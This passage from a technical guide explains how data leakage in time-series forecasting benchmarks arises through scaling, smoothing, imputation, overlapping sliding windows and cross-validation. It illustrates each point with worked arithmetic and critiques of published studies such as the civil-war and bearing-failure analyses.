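How much a model can gain from a scaler fitted on the full series depends on how much history the model reads. In a random walk of 100 steps with the last 20 as the test period, knowing the average of those 20 values would remove about 80% of the persistence forecast's MSE. A model would need the whole training history as input to work out that average, and it would not learn the exact rule from training windows that end before the cutoff. With only the last scaled value as input, the gain at 20 steps is about 1%.

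Full-range scaling also lowers the reported error without changing any forecast. An error of one unit becomes 0.14 on the training scale and 0.11 on the full-range scale, so RMSE in scaled units falls by 22%.

Apicella and colleagues tested leaky scaling by training a small neural network on synthetic binary classification data, with ten repetitions, and adding a shift to every test feature. As the shift grew, the scores with training-only scaling changed because the model could not adapt. The scores with leaky scaling stayed stable because the scaling constants already reflected part of the shift. The data were not time series, but a panel with a trend has the same kind of shift between its training and test periods. They accept that the leak can be negligible when the training sample closely resembles the whole dataset, but argue that this is rare in real data.

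### Smoothing and decomposition

A centred three-point average replaces each value with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. For shop A on 6 May, the last training day, the average is (24 + 27 + 26) / 3 = 25.67, and the 26 is the first test value. Apicella and colleagues consider this leak minimal because it affects only the points next to the cutoff. They are right about the contamination from test data, but if the builder smooths the inputs and keeps the raw values as targets, the last input of every window also contains a third of the next value.

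A centered three-point average includes the next value, which is the target in one-step forecasting. For a series of independent draws, giving the model the latest smoothed value lowers the MSE of the best forecast by a third, and giving it the latest two lowers it by 60%. If the model also receives the raw values, it can solve for the target exactly. For example, if the last two raw values are 24 and 27 and their average with the target is 25.67, the target is 3 × 25.67 − 27 − 24 ≈ 26. A trailing average doesn't leak the target because it uses only the current value and the two before it.

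Decomposition often gives a model both the smoothed and the raw values. It splits a series into components, such as a slow trend and faster fluctuations, that add up to the original. A centered three-point average splits shop A's series into the average and a remainder. A model that reads both components can add them to recover the raw values, then use the average to work out the next one. Common methods include wavelet transforms, which separate patterns of different widths, and empirical or variational mode decomposition, which extract oscillations from the data.

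Many of these methods also give weight to values both before and after a point. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves this for the empirical wavelet transform, which gives the value a given number of months ahead the same weight as the value that many months back. Other methods have no fixed weights, but their components still change when the series gets longer.

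Decomposing the whole series and then splitting the components is a common practice called one-time decomposition. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 works that used it. In *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform*, Du, Zhao and Lei (2017) found that hydrological models built this way had falsely low prediction errors and then made large errors in testing.

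Smoothing the test targets can also cause leakage. Wavelet denoising removes small fluctuations from a series, so if the builder applies it to the test targets, the score measures the distance to a smoothed curve. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) estimates that this can lower the reported RMSE on the S&P 500 by 10 to 20 index points without improving forecasts of actual prices. It regards denoising only the training targets as legitimate.

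A smoother fitted only on the training period can still leak future values within that period. *WaVeFuse* (2026), a model for equity indices, estimates its denoising thresholds from training data, then denoises the whole training split at once. The paper argues that this rules out look-ahead because the test period is excluded, but each denoised training input still depends on later training values, including its own targets. The model can learn to rely on this leaked information, which will not be available in live use. If the test fold is also denoised all at once, the same leak inflates the test score.

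The safe rule is to run the transform separately for each forecast origin, on data up to that origin, in training as well as in testing. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), a study of electricity load, describes three ways to do it:

- A moving window decomposes only the values in the model's input window. *VMDNet* (2025), another electricity model, works this way.
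- Walk-forward decomposition uses the whole history up to the origin and passes only the latest part of each component to the model. The load study uses this.
- Padding first extends the series past its end with the forecasts of a simple model, so that the transform has something on both sides of the last real value.

When a series is decomposed using only data up to the forecast origin, the latest component values are the least reliable because there is no later data to estimate them from. A forecaster depends on those values most. The decomposition must also be rerun at each origin, so a panel of 1,000 shops with 365 daily origins needs 365,000 decompositions instead of 1,000.

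### Features that summarise a whole series

Global models often receive features of each entity, such as its average level, trend strength or seasonality. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that standard feature collections, including tsfeatures and catch22, leak if they are computed over the full series. For a series from 1 to 10 with 1 to 8 as the training part, the average is 5.5 over the full series and 4.5 over the training part, and the difference is entirely due to the test values. They recommend extracting features from training data only and, where the features vary over time, recomputing them periodically or for each input window, which can take a lot of computation.

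Choosing features is also a form of fitting. If a researcher keeps the features that correlate best with the outcome in the whole dataset, the choice depends partly on the test outcomes. Apicella and colleagues cite a review of 69 studies that classified attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. In at least 15.9% of those studies, the researchers selected features before splitting the data.

### The civil-war study

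A model-based imputer can distort results far more than a scaler, because it learns how the variables relate to each other and sometimes to the outcome. In 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a Random Forest predicted the onset of civil war much better than logistic regression did, using a country-year panel and a separate test set. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran the study, they found that over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which the original paper did not report, and that 70 of the 90 variables had no test values.

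Muchlinski and colleagues had filled the gaps in the training and test data together, and the imputer treated the outcome as one more variable. It therefore filled a test row's missing inputs using whether a war broke out in that row, together with the relationships it had learned from the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan replaced it with an imputer that learned only from training rows. The table gives the AUC of the Random Forest and of three older logistic regression models, named after their authors:

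| Model | Published | Rerun with the leak | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Random Forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The leak raised every score and changed the ranking. After the correction, the best logistic model outperformed the Random Forest. The forest's most important variable, agricultural exports as a share of GDP, shows why. In the original data, its values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the imputed values fell in narrow ranges that did not overlap. A Random Forest can learn that a narrow band of values goes with peace, whereas a logistic regression with one coefficient per variable can only learn that war becomes more or less likely as the value rises.

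The corrected AUCs don't reliably measure how predictable civil war is, because the test inputs are still almost entirely imputed. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point and do not endorse testing on such data.

A simulation isolated the effect using 2,000 cases, half with a war, and one input drawn from a normal distribution whose mean was one standard deviation higher for the war cases. The simulation split the cases in half at random, deleted between 0% and 95% of the inputs, and imputed both halves together by the original method. Over 100 runs, the Random Forest's accuracy rose as more data went missing. Without leakage it would have fallen, because the best possible accuracy is about 69% with complete inputs and about 51% with 95% of them missing.

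Two later studies, by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Wang, inherited the error by reusing the published imputed training file, in which 17.4% of the values had originally been missing. When Kapoor and Narayanan imputed the training and test sets separately from the original data, the AUC of Colaresi and Mahmood's Random Forest fell from 0.91 to 0.75, below the 0.79 of a logistic model. In Wang's study, the AUC of the best machine-learning model fell from 0.94 to 0.82, against 0.81 for the best logistic model. These corrected figures may still be too high, because the imputer filled each test set as a batch, which a live forecaster might not have, and it needs the outcomes as input.

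Two published critiques of the 2016 study missed the imputation error, and it survived in the revised code. Kapoor and Narayanan found it by checking the code of 12 civil-war studies. Only the four that claimed machine learning was better than logistic regression had leaks. None of the errors was visible in the papers' text.

### How much later data to let into the fills

Imputing from past data alone avoids this leakage but makes the fills noisier. Blanchet and colleagues study this trade-off for an investor with gaps in past stock returns. In their model, each stock's daily return is a fixed mean plus noise, and only the mean has to be estimated. The imputer fills a gap with the expected return given that mean and the other stocks' returns that day.

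In one simulation, half the returns are missing over 100 training days, and none are missing over the next 100 test days. For a single stock, ignoring information from other stocks, the standard error of the estimated mean is 0.20 using the training data and 0.12 using the full panel. But 100 of the 150 observations behind the second estimate come from the test period. If a stock does well in the test period, its missing training returns are filled with higher values, so the investor buys more of it and the portfolio's test return is inflated.

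Their first version of the method blends the training-only and full-panel estimates. *Bayesian Imputation with Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff* generalises it to any number of estimates, in four steps:

1. Estimate the mean from the training period alone, then again with successively more of the test period, up to the full panel. Each estimate is a probability distribution with its own centre and spread.
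2. Combine the distributions with a set of weights. One version takes a weighted average of the centres, and another also gives precise estimates more influence.
3. Set a tolerance for how far the combined centre may lie from the training-only centre, and choose the weights that minimise the variance within that limit.
4. Draw means from the combined distribution, and fill the gaps once for each draw.

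Suppose a scaler centres a stock's returns on a weighted average of its training mean, 0.1, and its full-panel mean, 0.3. If the centre can differ from the training mean by at most 0.05, the full-panel mean can have a weight of at most 0.25, which puts the centre at 0.15. A tolerance of zero keeps the centre at the training mean, and a tolerance of 0.2 or more allows it to equal the full-panel mean.

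Look-ahead bias here is the portfolio's return in the test period minus its return in a later period whose data the imputer did not use. The quantity minimised is the square of this bias, when it is positive, plus the variance of the difference across repeated fills. An intermediate tolerance was best every time on simulated returns for ten stocks, with 500 panels for each of four patterns of missing data.

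They also hid values in two sets of real daily returns, one for ten large companies in 2015 and 2016 and one for ten industry portfolios in 2017 and 2018. An intermediate tolerance was best in most cases. For the industry portfolios, a larger tolerance worked better when a whole block of early returns or the largest returns were missing. Combining several estimates generally did better than blending only the two extremes.

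The real-data tests computed the covariances between stocks from the complete panel before hiding any values, an advantage an investor would not have. The stated justification is that means are much harder to estimate than variances. The best tolerance also depends on the pattern of gaps, and an investor would have to choose it by cross-validation because the later returns would not exist yet.

### Fit, freeze, apply forward, refit

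The same procedure works for scalers, imputers, denoising thresholds and selected features:

1. Split the data first, and fit every constant on rows from before the cutoff.
2. Save the constants together with the model, and leave them unchanged during the test.
3. Prepare the test inputs one forecast origin at a time, using only rows up to that origin.
4. Convert the forecasts back to the original units and score them against raw, measured values.
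5. When the cutoff moves forward, refit the constants and retrain the model together.

For the series from 1 to 10, the frozen minimum and maximum are 1 and 8, so the test values 9 and 10 scale to 1.14 and 1.29. Values above 1 are correct here, and clipping them would hide the rise. If the cutoff then moves to after the 9, the new range is 1 to 9 and the 9 scales to 1. On the old scale, 1 represented 8, so a model trained on that scale would treat the 9 as an 8. The constants and the model therefore have to change together.

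If part of the training period serves as a validation set, the fitted constants should come only from data before it. Apicella and colleagues describe a network that stops training when its validation error stops improving. If the scaler was also fitted on the validation rows, the network may stop at the wrong point. This does not inflate the test score and may even lower it.

Freezing the constants still leaves some look-ahead inside the training period, because a window from the first week is scaled by a maximum that the series reached much later. This does not give the model an advantage in the test, where all the constants are known at the origin. However, the model can learn that scaled values never exceed 1, which is wrong for a growing series. Hewamalage and colleagues show that machine-learning models without suitable preprocessing have little capacity to predict beyond the range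 they trained on. Differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one, helps with trends and has no constants to fit.

### Scaling per entity, per window or across entities

A panel offers three sources for the scaling constants: each entity's own training period, each input window, or all entities pooled. The table divides the two shops' sales on 6 May, 27 and 58, by the mean from each source:

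| Source of the mean | Mean, shop A | Scaled sales, A | Mean, shop B | Scaled sales, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training period | 23.2 | 1.17 | 53.4 | 1.09 |
| Latest three-day window | 25.3 | 1.07 | 55.7 | 1.04 |
| Both shops pooled | 36.9 | 0.73 | 36.9 | 1.57 |

Scaling per entity brings the sales of large and small shops to a similar scale, so a global model can learn from both. The scaling constants go out of date if sales grow, and a shop that opened just before the cutoff has few values to estimate them from. If its first two days bring sales of 10 and 14, min-max scaling turns them into 0 and 1, and an ordinary day with sales of 18 becomes 2.

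Scaling per window adapts to growth and satisfies the admissibility test even in training, as long as the mean is computed from the inputs alone. In shop A's first window, the inputs average 21 but the inputs and targets together average 22.4, so using the combined mean would leak the coming rise in sales to the model. The method needs only w past values per entity, so it suits new entities best. However, it removes the overall level from the model's inputs, and a window of identical values has a standard deviation of zero, so standardising needs a minimum divisor.

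Scaling constants pooled across entities work even for an entity with no history. They preserve differences in level between entities. This helps when the level itself matters, as with blood pressure, but in sales data it lets the largest shops dominate the squared error. Pooling also requires a shared cutoff date. If each series has its own cutoff, the pooled mean includes some entities' values that were recorded during other entities' test periods.

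For entities with little history, a builder can combine the entity's own mean with the pooled mean. With n observations, the combined mean is (n × own mean + k × pooled mean)/(n + k), where k is the variance within entities divided by the variance between them, both estimated from data before the cutoff. If a patient has one heart-rate reading of 110, the pooled mean is 85 and k = 1, the combined mean is 97.5. Shops differ so much in size that k is close to zero, so two days of sales outweigh the pooled mean. For an entity that first appears after the cutoff, the builder can apply the same formula to its own values up to each forecast origin.

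Some pipelines instead subtract the average across all entities on each date. This is safe for inputs if every entity's value was available at the forecast origin. Subtracting the average from the targets removes the common shock, so in the simple model from the comparison of splits, the expected error of a time split falls from E + L to about E. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank shops or stocks on a given day. But it understates the error for anyone forecasting actual sales, because they would have to add back an average that is not known until the day is over.

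## Cutting sliding windows around the cutoff

After filling the gaps and freezing the scaler, the builder cuts each series into windows of w + h consecutive steps. A window can start well before the cutoff and end after it, so splitting the rows at the cutoff does not determine which windows belong in training.

### The arithmetic on 100 steps

With w = 10, h = 5 and a stride of 1, an entity with 100 steps yields 86 windows. The first has steps 1 to 10 as inputs and steps 11 to 15 as targets, and the last starts at step 86. A common approach is to cut all the windows first and then train on the first 80%, which here is 68 windows.

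| Window | Role | Inputs | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | training | 64 to 73 | 74 to 78 |
| 68 | last in training | 68 to 77 | 78 to 82 |
| 69 | first in the test | 69 to 78 | 79 to 83 |

Windows 68 and 69 share h − 1 = 4 target steps, 79 to 82. Their shared inputs are harmless, because a forecaster at step 78 would have had them. The shared targets break the second condition of the admissibility test, because the model forecasting from step 78 has already trained on steps 79 to 82.

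Purging removes the training windows whose targets overlap in time with those of the test set. Windows 65 to 68 each have at least one target after step 78, so purging removes all four and leaves window 64 as the last training window. The number of windows to remove is h − 1 with a stride of 1, and ⌈h/s⌉ − 1 with a stride of s. Here, a stride of 2 would require removing two windows and a stride of 5 would require removing none. At h = 1 nothing leaks, because the last training target is the value at the first test origin, which a forecaster would already know.

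The damage from a missing purge depends mostly on the size of the test set. In the example, the 18 test windows contain 90 target values, and 10 of those (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) also served as training targets. That is 11%. For a horizon of 12 steps and a stride of 1, the share looks like this:

| Test windows per entity | Scored values that were also training targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 6 | 71% |
| 24 | 23% |
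| 240 | 2% |

A panel benchmark that tests only on each entity's last window belongs at the top of the table, however many entities it has, while a single long series usually belongs near the bottom. Without a purge, a global model trains on 11 of every 12 target values in the test set, even with a thousand shops.

### Purged windows belong in neither set

Sources differ by one on the width of the gap only because they count different things. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026), which traces purging to a 2018 work by López de Prado, sets the gap at h, measured from the last training origin to the first test origin. In the example, that distance is five steps, from step 73 to step 78, with four windows missing in between.

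A correct purge is easy to undo at the next step. *Advance warning of γ-ray blazar flares from Fermi-LAT light curves* (2026) follows many blazars, which are galaxies with bright and variable jets, and predicts whether each will flare within the next 90 days. The cutoff is day 60,000 on the astronomers' calendar (25 February 2023). The paper correctly trains only on windows that end by day 59,910, so every 90-day outcome is complete at the cutoff.

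But the held-out set begins directly after day 59,910. If a held-out window ends on day 59,911, its outcome period overlaps the last training window's by 89 days, and nobody forecasting on that day could have known training outcomes through day 60,000. If the backtest scores such windows, the purge does not prevent the leak for them. The same leak occurs in the 100-step example if windows 65 to 68 move into the test set, because the first test origin then moves back to step 74.

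Purging removes a small share of the training windows from a long series but can remove all of them from a short one. Suppose a patient stays for 100 hours and the model reads 48 hours to predict the next 24, which gives 29 windows. An 80% cut puts 23 of them in training, and the purge removes h − 1 = 23, so the patient contributes no training windows. Testing on the last window alone would leave five for training. If most stays are this short and the benchmark is meant to measure accuracy on new patients, holding out whole patients is usually better.

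In the 100-step example, the purge discards 20 target values, although only 10 of them lie after step 78. If the training loss sums a separate error for each step ahead, the builder can instead keep windows 65 to 68 and leave only the 10 late values out of the loss. The model then gets somewhat fewer examples at the longer horizons.

In a panel, it matters whether the purge is measured in rows or in time steps. *4Cast Lab* sets it as a number of rows, which equals the number of time steps when the table holds one series. In a pooled table with one row per shop per day, dropping the last four rows would remove four shops' rows for one day. The safest rule is to drop every window, from any entity, whose target became available after the first test origin. Under a shared cutoff, this also prevents leakage from other entities. If each series has its own cutoff, purging within each series doesn't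 remove the calendar overlap between entities.

### Splitting the series before cutting windows

The other way to avoid shared targets is to split the raw series first and cut windows inside each part. *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of machine learning on wearable devices, recommends this order where possible. It is safe, but in forecasting it leaves the first values after the cutoff unscored. If training ends at step 78, the first 10 of the 22 test steps can serve only as inputs, so the benchmark starts scoring at step 89.

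| Procedure | Training windows | Test windows | First scored step | Shared target steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut windows first, no purge | 68 | 18 | 79 | 4 |
| Cut windows first, purge 4 | 64 | 18 | 79 | 0 |
| Split first, separate parts | 64 | 8 | 89 | 0 |
| Split first, test inputs may reach back | 64 | 18 | 79 | 0 |

Letting test windows take inputs from the last w steps of the training period restores the lost targets, and the result is identical to a purge. *Hopformer* (2026) does this for panels of sales and electricity series, defining its training, validation and test sets by the dates of the targets. Training targets must lie wholly inside the fitting period, and the first test forecast starts on the first test date, using inputs from the days before. If the test period is short, requiring inputs to fall inside it can leave no test windows. A shop with 30 test days, w = 28 and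 h = 7 has none under that rule, but 24 if inputs may come from earlier days.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how the order of windowing and splitting affects a model's score. They trained an LSTM on 1,462 days of temperatures, with ten runs for each setting. With an 80/20 split in time, a ten-day window and a one-day horizon, the RMSE averaged 1.657 when they cut the windows first and 1.660 when they split first. The 0.16% gap is far smaller than the spread between runs.

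That is expected from the arithmetic, since nothing can leak at h = 1. Cutting windows before splitting raised the error by 2.5% for forecasts two days ahead and lowered it by 2.6% for forecasts three days ahead. No more than two of roughly 290 target days could have leaked in these cases, so both changes are probably noise or come from the early test days that are dropped when the split comes first. The gaps reached 20.5% only in ten-fold cross-validation, where most test blocks have training data on both sides.

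### Shuffled windows

Leakage is confined to the boundary only if the windows stay in order, and some studies shuffle them before splitting. With an 80/20 split, each neighbour of a test window then has an 80% chance of landing in training, so the chance that neither does is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. About 96% of test windows therefore have an immediate neighbour in training that shares w − 1 of its w inputs.

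The leakage is worse for targets. With h = 5, each value is a target in five different windows. A scored value is new to the model only if the other four windows also land in the test set, which happens 0.16% of the time. At h = 1 no two windows share a target, but the model still trains on windows from after the test dates.

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how large the leak from overlapping windows can get. Their models use the magnetic field recorded by a phone to tell which stretch of a historic silver mine someone is walking through. Successive windows of length L at stride s share (L − s)/L of their samples, or 99.86% at L = 700 and s = 1. Across 112 model configurations, the median precision was 0.992 with shuffled windows, 0.797 on a phone that had contributed no training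 data, and 0.532 on a new person with a new phone.

New phones and new people are harder for legitimate reasons, so not all of the gap is leakage. Comparing strides gives better evidence of leakage. Among otherwise identical configurations, raising the stride from 2 to 20 samples lowered the shuffled score by a median of 0.042, and raising it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Longer strides also leave fewer training windows, so some of that fall comes from having less training data.

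The shuffled scores didn't help with choosing a model either. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 with shuffled windows, those with higher scores tended to do worse on new phones (rank correlation −0.56) and new people (−0.65). Platte and colleagues conclude that a random-split score should be treated only as an upper bound and reported with the overlap. That seems a good minimum, but readers who want to know how a model will perform in use also need its scores on new phones and people.

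One way to remove the shared samples is to lengthen the stride. *ST-GAT* (2026), a system that detects network intrusions, cuts windows of 20 traffic records at a stride of 20, so no record occurs in two windows. For forecasting, the stride would have to be w + h, or 15 in the example, which reduces 86 windows to 6. A milder form of the problem remains, because adjacent windows can be very similar even when they share no samples.

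### The bearing data

An extreme case comes from predictive maintenance. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, took a NASA recording of a test rig that ran until a bearing failed and reduced it to 3,999 rows of vibration statistics. A neural network reads 30 consecutive rows and classifies the condition of the rig. They kept the network and the recording the same and changed how they divided the data:

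| Division | Test accuracy | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows, then cut windows | 21.7% | single run |
| Cut windows at stride 1, then shuffle them | 99.90% | 0.20 |
| 16 separate chunks | 13.03% | 26.06 |
| 44 separate chunks | 30.00% | 15.49 |

Shuffling the rows produces windows of 30 unrelated moments, so the 21.7% score, against 25% for guessing among four classes, reflects a broken task and doesn't measure leakage. The 99.90% score comes from leakage. The condition classes are stages of the run, which in the final version are the first 55%, the next 25% and the last 20%. A test window's neighbour in training therefore almost always has the same class, and it shares 29 of the test window's 30 rows, so the network only has to recognise the window.

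In the third and fourth rows, the researchers cut the recording into separate chunks, assigned whole chunks to training, validation or test, and then cut windows inside each chunk. The test set was missing some classes with 16 chunks but included every class with 44.

The 30.00% accuracy means that training failed, so the fall from 99.90% does not measure the size of the leak. The first class covers more than half of the run, so a model that always predicted it would be right about half the time. Shamim and colleagues report that validation accuracy collapsed within the first five epochs, and that their stopping rule was based only on the network's other task, estimating remaining life. The training set had also shrunk to 368 windows before they added synthetic ones, compared with roughly 2,800 at stride 1. The test set has only 84 windows from seven chunks, so one chunk accounts for 14 percentage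 points. The standard deviation does not reflect this, because all five runs used the same chunks.

The remedy stops windows from sharing rows but does not put them in time order. The researchers assigned the chunks at random within each class, so a test chunk from the middle of the run has training chunks before and after it. The model can interpolate between them, which it could not do when monitoring a live machine, where only earlier data is available.

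Splitting this dataset by time would not work either. The last class occurs only at the end of the run, so the model would never train on it. More fundamentally, each row's label depends on when the machine eventually failed, as with the hard drives earlier, so no split of a single run can pass the admissibility test. The only sound test is on another machine, and this recording contains only one run.

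### Windows that run from one entity into the next

A sliding-window function applied to a pooled table will cut some windows that span two entities. If the eight days of shop A are stacked on top of the eight days of shop B, a function with w = 3 and h = 2 returns 12 windows, of which only 8 lie within one shop. One of the other four uses shop A's sales for 6 to 8 May to predict shop B's sales for 1 and 2 May. This window is meaningless as an example, and it also puts two of A's test values into the inputs of what looks like a training window for B.

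The study of the bearing data appears to have this problem in its second dataset, NASA's simulated turbofan engines, which has 20,631 rows from 100 engines that each run until they fail. The procedure sorts the table by engine and time and cuts it into chunks of 150 rows, and the published algorithm has no step that keeps a chunk from running past the end of one engine's rows into the next engine's.

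The published counts also suggest that the table was cut every 150 rows regardless of engine. There are 137 chunks, with 11,400 training windows, 2,601 validation windows and 2,520 test windows. If each 150-row chunk yields 120 windows, 95 chunks give exactly the training count and 21 give the test count. Another 20 chunks, plus a longer last one with 201 windows, give the validation count. Cutting by engine would be unlikely to produce such round numbers, because engines vary in length.

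A 30-row window spans 29 row-to-row steps, and 99 of the table's 20,630 steps go from one engine to the next. So about 14% of the windows should contain two engines. These windows start with an engine close to failure and end with a new one. Because the label comes from the last row, the right answer is nearly always "healthy", and a model can infer this from the sudden jump in the sensor readings. This probably makes the test somewhat easier, though we can't tell by how much from the published results.

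The chunks also split engines between the sets. An average engine lasts 206 rows, so it spans at least two chunks, and each chunk gets its own random assignment. Most test chunks therefore probably have another chunk from the same engine in training, whose labels reveal when that engine will fail. The procedure's audit checks that no two sets share a row, so it detects neither problem.

These faults don't make the study's main warning wrong, but its 84.12% accuracy on the engine data is not yet free of leakage. Assigning whole engines to training or test before cutting any windows would fix both faults. It would also measure how well the model does on engines it wasn't trained on, which is what a maintenance team would want to know.

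### Activity recognition

Researchers who recognise activities from body-worn sensors have argued about overlapping windows for longer than most. In their task, the label describes the window itself, such as "walking" for five seconds of movement, so two windows that share inputs also share part of the answer. Sharing inputs between training and test windows therefore leaks label information in activity recognition, though it is harmless at the boundary of a forecasting benchmark.

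*Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) compared random folds with folds that hold out whole people, using data from 17 people who performed 33 fitness exercises. The overlapping windows started every 200 milliseconds, so consecutive five-second windows shared 4.8 seconds. The paper scored models by F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. Random folds raised the F1 of two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and decision trees, by about 10% without overlap and 16% with it, but hardly changed the F1 of two simpler methods. This makes sense, since a nearest-neighbour classifier looks up the most similar training window, and random folds supply a near copy.

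Overlapping the windows gave no benefit when the people in the test set did not appear in the training data, even though it produced almost nine times as much data. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for small devices, cites the same conclusion as its reason for not varying the overlap between windows.

The warning had little effect at first. Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, listed 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splits. One of them had tried to preserve the order of events by stacking windows in pairs before shuffling, which still let neighbouring pairs land on opposite sides. Tello and colleagues then ran their own comparison on three datasets:

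| Dataset | What they held out together | F1, random windows | F1, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan (motion sensors in a home) | whole days | 95.17 | 56.64 |
| PAMAP2 (worn sensors) | whole people | 91.97 | 85.73 |
| MHEALTH (worn sensors) | whole people | 97.95 | 85.77 |

The Milan result is the most informative about windows because the sensors stayed in one home and only the days changed. Its windows of 30 sensor events moved forward one event at a time. Taking morning medicine and taking evening medicine set off the same sensors, yet the model identified each correctly more than 72% of the time with random windows, and less than 23% of the time with whole days held out. The grouped folds were not in date order, so even the grouped score of 56.64 may overstate how well the model would do on future days. The grouped tests on the other two datasets each used data from two people.

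Removing the overlap between windows is not enough to prevent leakage when the same person's windows appear in both the training and test sets. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (Pebrianto, 2026) tested random splitting on two datasets of phone sensor recordings. It raised the average F1 across activities by 0.033 on UCI-HAR, whose windows overlap by half, and by 0.093 on KU-HAR, whose windows don't overlap. This does not show that overlap is harmless, because the datasets differ in other ways (KU-HAR has 18 activities and UCI-HAR has 6).

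*Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* (Shinde, Shete and Mehendale, 2026) reports a similar inflation with muscle signals. The researchers recorded three gestures from 13 people in three sessions each, reattaching the electrodes every time, and cut the recordings into 0.6-second windows that overlapped by 0.2 seconds. They originally pooled all the windows and split them individually, which they later found had overstated accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. They then held out whole repetitions of a gesture, whole sessions or whole people, and accuracy on new people was 80.2%. Holding out whole people is the right test if the arm has to work for a new user without recalibration.

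Dehghani and colleagues add that, conversely, testing a system that learns from its own user on people it wasn't trained on would make it look worse than it is. The right design for such a system is a time split within each recording. *IMU-Bench* (2026) splits one dataset this way, training on the first 80% of a recording, testing on the last 20% and removing one 2.56-second window at the boundary. The gap has to match the window length rather than the horizon, because here the inputs must not overlap.

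Grouping by person also depends on correct identities. In another dataset that *IMU-Bench* examined, the data for test participant 48 was a byte-for-byte copy of the data for training participant 46.

### Building the windows

For a forecasting panel, the steps are:

1. Sort by entity and time, and start a new segment wherever the entity changes or the record has a long gap. Cut windows only inside a segment.
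2. Choose the first test origin, and define the sets by the dates of their targets.
3. Remove from training every window with a target that became available after that origin, and put the removed windows in neither set.
4. Let test inputs reach back into the training period.
5. Choose the training stride and the test stride separately.

A single cutoff needs no embargo, because no training data follows the test period.

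In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) split movement recordings into sessions at long gaps. In one dataset, they start a new session at any gap longer than five times the person's median sampling interval, and in another at any gap longer than a second. If a window spanned an unmarked gap, the model would be trained on readings far apart in time as if they were adjacent.

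If the builder wants to compare several input lengths, the second and third steps leave shorter inputs with more training windows. With training ending at step 78 and h = 5, there are 64 windows for w = 10 but only 34 for w = 40. *Hopformer* avoids this by using only the origins that leave room for the longest input, whatever length a model uses.

Overlap between training windows leaks nothing, so the builder can choose the training stride based on accuracy and compute. A stride of 1 gives the most examples, about a million for a thousand shops with three years of daily data, but many are nearly identical. *Hopformer* starts a training window on every possible day for its sales data. A longer stride often reduces accuracy only slightly, as the 2019 fitness study found for activities.

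The test stride should match how people will use the forecasts. If a shop orders stock every Monday, the test origins should fall on Mondays. Starting the test windows at the first test origin, rather than wherever the training stride lands, keeps them the same for every model.

The test stride also determines how much each step counts in the score. In the 100-step example, a stride of 1 scores step 79 once and each of steps 83 to 96 five times. A stride of 5 gives four test windows and scores steps 79 to 98 once each, but leaves the last two steps unscored. A stride equal to the horizon can also line up with a cycle in the data. With daily sales, h = 7 and a stride of 7, the one-day-ahead forecast always falls on the same weekday, so its error reflects that weekday as much as the horizon.

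Overlapping test windows make the average error look more certain than it is, though they do not bias it through leakage. Shi and colleagues kept the training overlap at 50% and varied only the test overlap. Going from no overlap to 75% gave almost four times as many test windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information. In simulations with two equally good models, a standard test at the 5% level that treated the windows as independent wrongly found a difference 5.4% of the time without overlap and 16.9% of the time at 75% overlap.

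The number of entities matters even more. When the claim was about new people, the same test gave a false positive in 72.4% of simulations. Comparing the models on one average per person reduced the rate to 5.5%. A panel of 50 patients with 10,000 test windows therefore provides roughly 50 independent observations about new patients, whatever the stride.

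## Tuning and cross-validating in time order

Each split so far has had a single cutoff, but benchmark builders often want several test periods, because one period may be unusual or because they need to compare settings before the final test. The usual method is k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k folds, tests on each one after training on the others, and averages the scores.

Assigning rows to folds at random leaks in the same way as a random row split. Many researchers leave the rows unshuffled, so that each fold is a block of consecutive dates. This removes most near copies of test rows from the training data, but the model can still train on data from after the test period. For example, if a panel of shops has daily sales from January 2021 to December 2025 and each year is a fold, the model tested on 2023 trains on 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. When 2021 is the test fold,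 all the training data comes from later years. Only the test on 2025 resembles a forecast, because the model trains on earlier years alone.

Using more folds doesn't reduce the average share of training folds that come after the test fold. With ten folds, the first test fold has nine later training folds, the second has eight, and the last has none. The average is 4.5 out of nine, or half.

### How much the later folds give away

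How much training on later data inflates a score depends on how close that data is to the test data. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* shows this on 3,000 simulated returns that are pure noise, so the true correlation between forecast and outcome is zero. The target at each step is the sum of the next 20 returns, the inputs are four moving averages of past returns, and the model copies the target of the most similar training row. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.318. Unshuffled five-fold, which trains on just as much later data, gave 0.004, with a standard error of 0.012.

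A second experiment in the paper removed every training row within a set distance of each test row. The false correlation was 0.340 when only the test row itself was removed, 0.134 with two steps removed on each side, 0.040 with six, and about zero with fourteen. In unshuffled folds of 600 steps, only test rows near the ends of a fold have training rows within fourteen steps.

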